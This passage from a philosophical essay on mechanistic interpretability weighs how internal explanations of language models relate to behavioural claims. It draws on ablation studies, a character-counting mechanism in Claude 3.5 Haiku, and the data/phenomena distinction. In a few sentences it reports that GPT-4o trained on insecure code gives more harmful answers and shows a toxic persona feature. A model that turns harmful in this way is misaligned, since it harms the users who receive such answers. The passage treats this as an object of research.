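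When the researchers disabled these heads, some kinds turned out to have been working against the nesting rule rather than carrying it out. In a second experiment, 79 small language models turned English statements into questions, and an attention pattern again predicted which grammatical rule a model would follow. Disabling the heads responsible for the pattern made no difference to the models' behaviour on new sentences. The patterns helped to predict the rule but were not its mechanism, so they support the use of internal evidence more than they support mechanistic accounts. The effects of disabling heads on familiar strings were also only weakly correlated with the effects on new ones. A circuit found with familiar inputs may thus be a poor guide to what happens with unfamiliar ones, which is a problem for Kästner and Crook.

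Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found a larger role for mechanisms. They predicted whether a language model would answer correctly on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, features with a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role. The two studies used different tasks and predicted different things, so both findings can be correct.

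Researchers can also correct a behavioural claim without looking inside the model. Lee and colleagues recount how language models scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Researchers changed the inputs and found that models could often answer correctly when given only one of the two sentences, so the scores were poor evidence that the models had compared them.

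### The nearest case in a commercial model

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, provide perhaps the clearest case in a commercial language model. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the line already contains. In one example, a line with a 50-character limit has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the total to 51, so the model should start a new line, whereas "tin" would still fit.

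The researchers tested line widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. In their account, the model keeps a running count of characters. Attention heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left, and the model then compares that space with the length of the predicted next word.

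To test the account, they changed the count directly:

new activation = original activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here μ₄₂ is the average activation for tokens where the line has reached 42 characters, and μ_c is the average for another count c. Making this change in only six dimensions of the activations changed whether the model started a new line. When the researchers deleted the dimensions that carry the count, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

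Gurnee and colleagues also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the model's counting mechanism. According to Li and colleagues, Gurnee's team worked out this failure by inspecting attention patterns. Studying the mechanism therefore revealed an exception to the behavioural claim that the model breaks lines in the right places.

The researchers also changed their initial description of the model's internals. They first tried probing and patching but made little progress, and later realised they had been looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly. Starting with a bad description delayed them, but it didn't determine what they eventually found.

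The case is limited because the illusions only restrict a behavioural claim that remains true for ordinary text, and because outsiders can't repeat the interventions without the model's weights, which Anthropic keeps private. But *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) applied the same method to another model and found that its character counts also lie along a helix-like curve, so at least that part of the account isn't unique to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

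Two earlier cases also come close to showing that an explanation can be more stable than the behaviour it explains. Knowing the circuit in GPT-2 small made it possible to predict the model's errors on prompts that repeated both names, though someone could have found those errors without knowing the circuit. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o showed a change that the main misalignment test missed.

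There seems to be no documented case in which researchers gave up an accepted claim about a language model's behaviour because of a mechanistic account that independent teams later confirmed. The reply to the sceptic is sound in principle, but so far only partial examples support it.

### Which behavioural claims describe phenomena

If an explanation can outlast one description of a behaviour, it matters which descriptions are worth explaining. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, discuss the statement that lead melts at 327 °C. An experimenter estimates this melting point by averaging thermometer readings that all differ slightly, rather than observing it. Bogen and Woodward call the readings data and the melting point a phenomenon. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but not why one reading came out a little low, since that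 also depends on the purity of the sample, the thermometer and when the observer looked.

Bogen and Woodward classify error rates in psychological experiments as data. By analogy, GPT-3's 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition is data, although it averages over many answers. We shouldn't expect a mechanistic account to explain that exact figure, which also reflects the worked examples in the prompt and the random choice of sums. But it might explain why the model often fails to carry a 1.

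Averaging thermometer readings gives a good estimate if the causes of error are independent, similar in size, additive, and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it. The errors from prompt formats don't meet these conditions. Sclar and colleagues found that changing the punctuation can have a huge effect, and answers that the software can't read nearly always lower a score. Averaging over many formats therefore gives a precise estimate of the average score for formats like those chosen, but not necessarily a better estimate of what the model can do.

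Agreement across procedures with different faults is a better sign that a behavioural claim describes a phenomenon. Two claims meet this standard: training on insecure code makes GPT-4o more likely to give harmful answers, and several models could do school mathematics. Claims about the exact rate of harmful answers do not, because the rate depends on the questions. The claim that GPT-4 lost the ability to recognise primes rests on one kind of prompt, so it has so far described little more than the results of that test.

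A phenomenon can be real and still depend on conditions. Lead melts at a different temperature under high pressure, but it still has a melting point. Likewise, the effect of insecure code can be real in GPT-4o and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini, because the claim can specify the model as a condition. But if the effect disappears when someone marks the same answers by another reasonable rule, the claim was partly about the marking.

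The distinction between data and phenomena also applies to mechanistic findings. The list of edges from a single circuit search is data. The claim that some attention heads copy the remaining name is a better candidate for a phenomenon, because it held in both GPT-2 small and Pythia. It would be unfair to compare that claim with a single benchmark score, or to compare one list of edges with GPT-4o's general tendency to become misaligned.
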